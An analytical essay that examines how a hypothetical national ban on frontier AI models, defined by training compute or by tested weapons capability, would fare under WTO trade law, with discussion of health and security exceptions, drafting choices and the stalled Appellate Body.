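Suppose that in 2027 a rich country with a small AI industry passes Measure A, the ban on supplying models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law has no end date, and its stated purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Officials have published no study of the danger. Every model the law removes from the market is foreign, while the largest domestic model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, stays on sale. In the 1990s the country opened computer services to foreign suppliers without listing any limits, so the government of the country exporting the banned models thinks it has a case.

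### Criticism of the draft

WTO members often criticise one another's bills in committee, so the exporting country would probably object before the law took effect. In June 2026 China objected in the Council for Trade in Services to the EU's draft revision of its Cybersecurity Act. According to the Chinese state media report *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (Global Times, 2026), the draft would let regulators identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" based on "non-technical risks" and shut out their firms as "high-risk suppliers". China called these factors unreasonable and arbitrary, and said the exclusions were disguised industrial protection. It asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions.

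No panel has ruled on the objection, and this account comes from one side. Still, it shows that an exporter can attack a law without disproving the danger, by arguing that the law describes the danger so loosely that officials could find it in any company they wanted to exclude.

Measure A is less exposed to this than the EU draft, because its numerical threshold of 10^26 applies to firms from every country. But "catastrophic harm from AI" is no more precise than "non-technical risks". Measure B is more exposed, because officials would decide which models can evade human control, a phrase that could mean many things.

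### The case against Measure A

If talks failed, the complainant would ask for a panel, normally three people with experience of trade law or diplomacy. The complainant would claim that the country promised to admit foreign computer services without limit and that its ban now sets a quota of zero for the most capable ones. It would add that the ban removes only foreign products and sends their customers to a domestic rival.

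The respondent's best reply is that it has set a standard for models, which any supplier from any country may meet. It might also argue that nobody was thinking of AI when it made its commitments. Türkiye made a similar argument when China challenged its extra duties on electric cars, saying that its old tariff commitments should not cover cars whose mass production nobody could have anticipated (Kanth 2026, *China wins dispute over Turkiye's duties on EVs, hybrid vehicles*). The panel rejected the argument in July 2026.

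The complainant would probably establish a breach of national treatment if it could show that customers had moved to the domestic model. The respondent should still contest the alleged breach. In the dispute over tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act, the United States contested none of the breaches that China alleged, so its whole defence depended on the public morals exception, and it lost in January 2026.

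The respondent must then show that a risk exists. Its best argument would start with Anthropic's CB-1 judgement on known weapons, then add the British tests of AI agents and the attack on Hugging Face. It would cite *EC–Asbestos* to argue that a risk need not be quantified and that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source.

The complainant would answer that this evidence covers only a few named models, mostly without their safeguards, rather than every model above 10^26 operations. It could also cite two recent defeats for Türkiye. In the electric car dispute, Türkiye argued that its duties protected domestic carmakers, that these carmakers build charging points, and that charging points persuade drivers to switch to electric cars, which cuts emissions. The panel found that Türkiye had not substantiated these claims and so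 had not shown that importing electric cars created a risk.

The earlier defeat concerned Türkiye's pressure on foreign drug companies to manufacture locally, which it said protected patients from shortages. Türkiye argued on appeal that the panel had wrongly required a health risk with "a substantial degree of probability". The arbitrators upheld the rejection of the health defence in an award that the WTO published in July 2022. A complainant in an AI case would quote the panel's phrase, and the respondent would reply that the Appellate Body has refused to set any minimum probability.

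The complainant would also search the parliamentary record. In the tax credit dispute, the panel compared the purpose that the United States claimed with what ministers and senators had said while the law was being passed. *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026) explains that they had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing, and that none of them had described the law in moral terms. If a minister had told parliament that Measure A would give local AI firms room to grow, the complainant would quote that speech prominently.

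On necessity, the respondent would argue that nobody can measure a catastrophe that did not happen. It would find some support in DFAT's *Third party oral statement of Australia* (2025), in which Australia's foreign ministry told the panel in the electric car case that some climate measures take time to show their effects. Australia also said that China had to identify any less restrictive alternatives. The complainant in the AI case would readily propose some, such as licences, outside tests and vetted access for models above the threshold.

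The respondent's case is weakest here, because it has no evidence that danger begins at 10^26 operations and it still allows the sale of the domestic model, which falls just below that threshold. Even a panel that accepted that some large models are dangerous would probably find a ban on all of them unnecessary.

If the respondent got past that stage, it would argue under the opening clause that the law names no country and exempts nobody. The complainant would then challenge how officials enforce it. In the electric car case, Türkiye checked after-sales service for imported cars through import permits but relied on fines for domestic ones. The panel found that this treated imports less favourably, and Türkiye could not show that the difference was necessary. An AI regulator that blocked foreign services in advance but investigated domestic developers only after complaints would face the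 same criticism.

The complainant would also ask whether the government's own ministries still used a banned model, since that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the model could kill millions. In the tax credit dispute, projects built with foreign steel lost only a bonus and kept the basic subsidy. The panel thought that a government with a real moral objection to the steel would not have subsidised those projects.

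### The same case against Measure B

Now suppose the country drops the figure for training compute. Its institute tests every leading model on sale, foreign and domestic, and bans four that it finds able to give material help with mass-casualty weapons.

The complainant could still argue that the ban amounts to a quota of zero, but its national-treatment claim is weaker. Domestic models have taken the same tests, and the respondent can argue that a model that helps someone make a weapon is not like one that doesn't. The argument about risk changes more, because the respondent now has a file on each banned product from a public body whose methods other scientists can check.

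The complainant's best reply is again that customers get a version with safeguards. The relay platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case would help the respondent a little, but the respondent's evidence would be much stronger if the institute had shown that its own testers could defeat the public safeguards within a few days.

On necessity, the respondent can measure how far the ban cuts public access to such models. The complainant would focus on vetted access and ask why a cancer hospital should lose a model because a stranger might misuse it. The respondent has no good answer to that under Measure B as it stands.

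The half of Measure B on evading human control would be harder to defend than the half on weapons. Unless the law defined "evading human control" by reference to a test, the complainant could repeat China's objection to the EU draft almost word for word. The respondent might therefore lose on control even if it won on weapons. Drafters would be wise to put the two in separate articles, with separate reasons, so that losing on one would not necessarily mean losing on the other.

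### Drafting choices that change the result

A risk assessment would help only if it were published before the vote on the rule. In *Colombia–Textiles*, Colombia defended extra duties on clothing and shoes as a measure against money laundering. The decree itself didn't mention money laundering, and the panel gave little weight to statements officials made after the dispute began. An earlier assessment would give a panel reasoning to review, which the deferential standard from the second hormones dispute requires. For Measure A, however, an honest assessment might show that nobody can justify the threshold.

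The level of protection a law states determines which alternative measures count as substitutes for it. If the law aims "to reduce the risk from AI", a complainant can argue that almost any safety rule does the same. If it aims to ensure that nobody outside approved laboratories can obtain material help with a mass-casualty weapon from an AI model, a licence that lets the public use a model with unreliable filters falls short. The more exact wording also binds the government, which would have to act against domestic models with the same flaw.

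A provisional term with a dated review would make the measure look less like permanent protection. China's complaints about the tax credits and the Turkish duties each took about 22 months to produce a panel report. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (American Society of International Law, 2026) says the panel on the tax credits recommended withdrawal by 1 October 2026, eight months after its report. A two-year ban could therefore expire before any deadline to remove it.

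Exporters could fairly call it an abuse if a government simply renewed the ban each time. A sound clause would end the ban automatically unless officials published new test results and explained why those results still justified the ban. Measure A needs such a clause more than Measure B. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about 7.5-fold in 22 months, so the panel would be judging a threshold that had already lost much of its meaning.

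A government has to treat domestic and foreign models equally in testing, enforcement and its own use, as well as in the wording of the ban. Many governments would also want to exempt their trading partners, and they could cite the electric car ruling. Türkiye did not charge its extra duties on cars from countries it had trade agreements with. The panel broadly accepted that these agreements excused the discrimination, except in the case of Venezuela, whose agreement left out several kinds of vehicle. But that ruling was about duties. A panel applying the opening clause of a health exception would be harder to persuade, because a model that could help with a weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a partner.

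**Tying the threshold to tested capability** would do most to make Measure A defensible. The law could require every model above 10^26 operations to pass a test before sale, and ban only those that failed. Training compute would then determine only which models officials test. The complainant could no longer propose testing as an alternative, because the law would already require it. None of the other changes would be enough for Measure A without this one.

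**An exemption for safety research** does the same for Measure B. If approved laboratories and hospitals may use a banned model under supervision, the complainant loses much of its argument for vetted access. The exemption must be open to foreign researchers and developers on the same terms, because if the only approved laboratory belongs to a local company the government favours, the exemption becomes the complainant's best evidence of protectionism.

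### The odds

Rangel's count of two successes in 48 defences is a campaign group's figure from 2022, and no one seems to have published a newer one. The count is less striking given his other finding that respondents lose about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling. At that rate, 48 defences would have produced about four successes. Governments mostly bring complaints they expect to win, so a low success rate for respondents is weak evidence of how strict the law is.

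Both successes, over American rules to protect sea turtles and dolphins, came after the United States had lost and amended its measures. A government that lost because of how it applied an AI ban could likewise correct the fault and keep the ban.

Defendants' record has not improved in the cases since 2022. Türkiye lost twice on health defences, the United States lost on a public morals defence, and the EU's palm oil rules failed the opening clause. In the case over cars, Türkiye lost at the first stage. Health defences had hardly ever failed at that stage in Rangel's count, and it is where an AI case would be most contested.

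### Pleading national security

A government that doubted its health evidence could rely on the security exceptions in GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis. These allow a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph in each article covers action to meet obligations under the United Nations Charter.

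The security exceptions are attractive because they let the government largely judge necessity for itself. It doesn't have to show that people's health is at risk or rule out a list of alternatives, and it may withhold secret information. These exceptions also lack the opening clause of the health exceptions, so a government could ban a rival country's models but not an ally's.

Russia won the first case argued on these terms, *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), which arose after it stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory. The panel held that it must decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. It otherwise required little more than that Russia's interests be genuine and the restrictions a plausible way to protect them.

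Later respondents did less well. In *Saudi Arabia–Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), the panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between the emergency and the refusal to prosecute a television pirate. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium and an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", finding that neither situation was a grave enough emergency.

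The United States holds that Article XXI is entirely self-judging, so a panel cannot review a government's decision to invoke it. In the dispute over Hong Kong labels, it did not at first say which of the article's listed situations it was relying on. The panel required it to identify one, and the United States then said that its evidence related most naturally to an emergency (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024, *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*). Naidu reports that the United States is now pressing in the reform talks for the exception to be fully self-judging. She thinks this would protect only countries powerful enough to sustain such claims.

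On the panels' reading, Measure A fits the emergency category badly. The emergency must already exist and must concern relations between states, but the ban is permanent and aims to prevent a future accident or crime. The military category is no easier to meet. Svetlicinii and Su argue that it contains a "purpose test", which requires the government to prove that the trade it restricts supplies a military establishment. A model that students use for their essays would fail this test. Svetlicinii and Su have in mind goods with both civilian and military uses, such as the advanced chips in China's 2022 complaint against American export controls.

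The paragraph on the United Nations Charter may suit the biological half of Measure B better. Svetlicinii and Su mention scholars who think Japan could defend its export controls as action that Security Council Resolution 1540 requires. It obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, and to control related technology, including technology on their own control lists. Before relying on the resolution, a government could add to its list models that tests show can help make such weapons. No panel has considered this argument, and the complainant would say that the resolution does not require a total ban.

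A government planning to plead security should put security in the law. USTR (2025), the office of the US Trade Representative, called one of the provisions that China challenged "expressly a matter of U.S. national security" because the provision rested on security elements in the legislation. The British superintelligence bill already comes close to doing this, since it defines the banned systems by the damage they could do to national security. A government can plead both security and health, but each plea makes the other easier to doubt. For example, if officials exempted allies because the aim was security, they would find it hard to convince the same panel that the models endanger everybody's life.

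### Who would decide

The respondent could delay the case only briefly, because it can block the first request for a panel but cannot block a second alone. On 24 November 2026, for example, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The larger obstacle comes after the panel rules, because either side may appeal and the Appellate Body has no members to hear an appeal.

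At the same November meeting, 132 governments proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body, and the United States refused again. The United States says the body created rights and obligations not found in the agreements, and has listed 56 examples. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body's paralysis to last for years.

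While an appeal is pending, WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report, so the losing government has no duty to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. By September 2026 governments had made 25 of these "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States appealed the ruling on its tax credits in this way.

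Even so, governments had brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, and many losing governments choose not to appeal. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system does not function but concedes that an appealed ruling "goes into the void".

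Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). In September 2026 it had 62 members, covering 60.4% of world trade, and its appeals go to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*). The members include the EU, China, Britain and Japan but not the United States. An award takes effect without a vote of the WTO's members, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*). In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed a panel in a patent dispute between the EU and China (Seun 2026, *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*).

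Who complains could therefore matter as much as the evidence. If the EU adopted Measure A and China complained, the loser could appeal to the arbitrators and would have to accept their award. If the United States complained and won, the EU could appeal to the non-functional Appellate Body and keep its ban. The EU has been the main promoter of the MPIA, but it made such an appeal in November 2025, in a steel dispute with Indonesia, which had declined arbitration. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that Indonesia appealed too.

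Governments outside the MPIA can still agree to arbitration for a single case, as Türkiye did with the EU over medicines, and they can do so late in a dispute. By June 2026 the EU and Indonesia had agreed on a procedure that allows appeal arbitration in their palm oil dispute, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*.

The United States might impose duties under its own law instead of taking the dispute to a WTO panel. The American duties that Brazil wants to challenge, of 25% and 12.5% on most of its goods, came from investigations under US trade law. Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026) lists digital trade and electronic payments among the subjects of the investigation behind the higher duty. A country that banned the largest American AI models could face similar duties within a year or so, long before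 any panel had considered its scientific evidence.

WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, one of the subjects of an information session on 27 October. That would end appeals into the void, but three panelists would then give the first ruling on whether a government may ban an AI model for fear of a catastrophe, and no higher body could review it.
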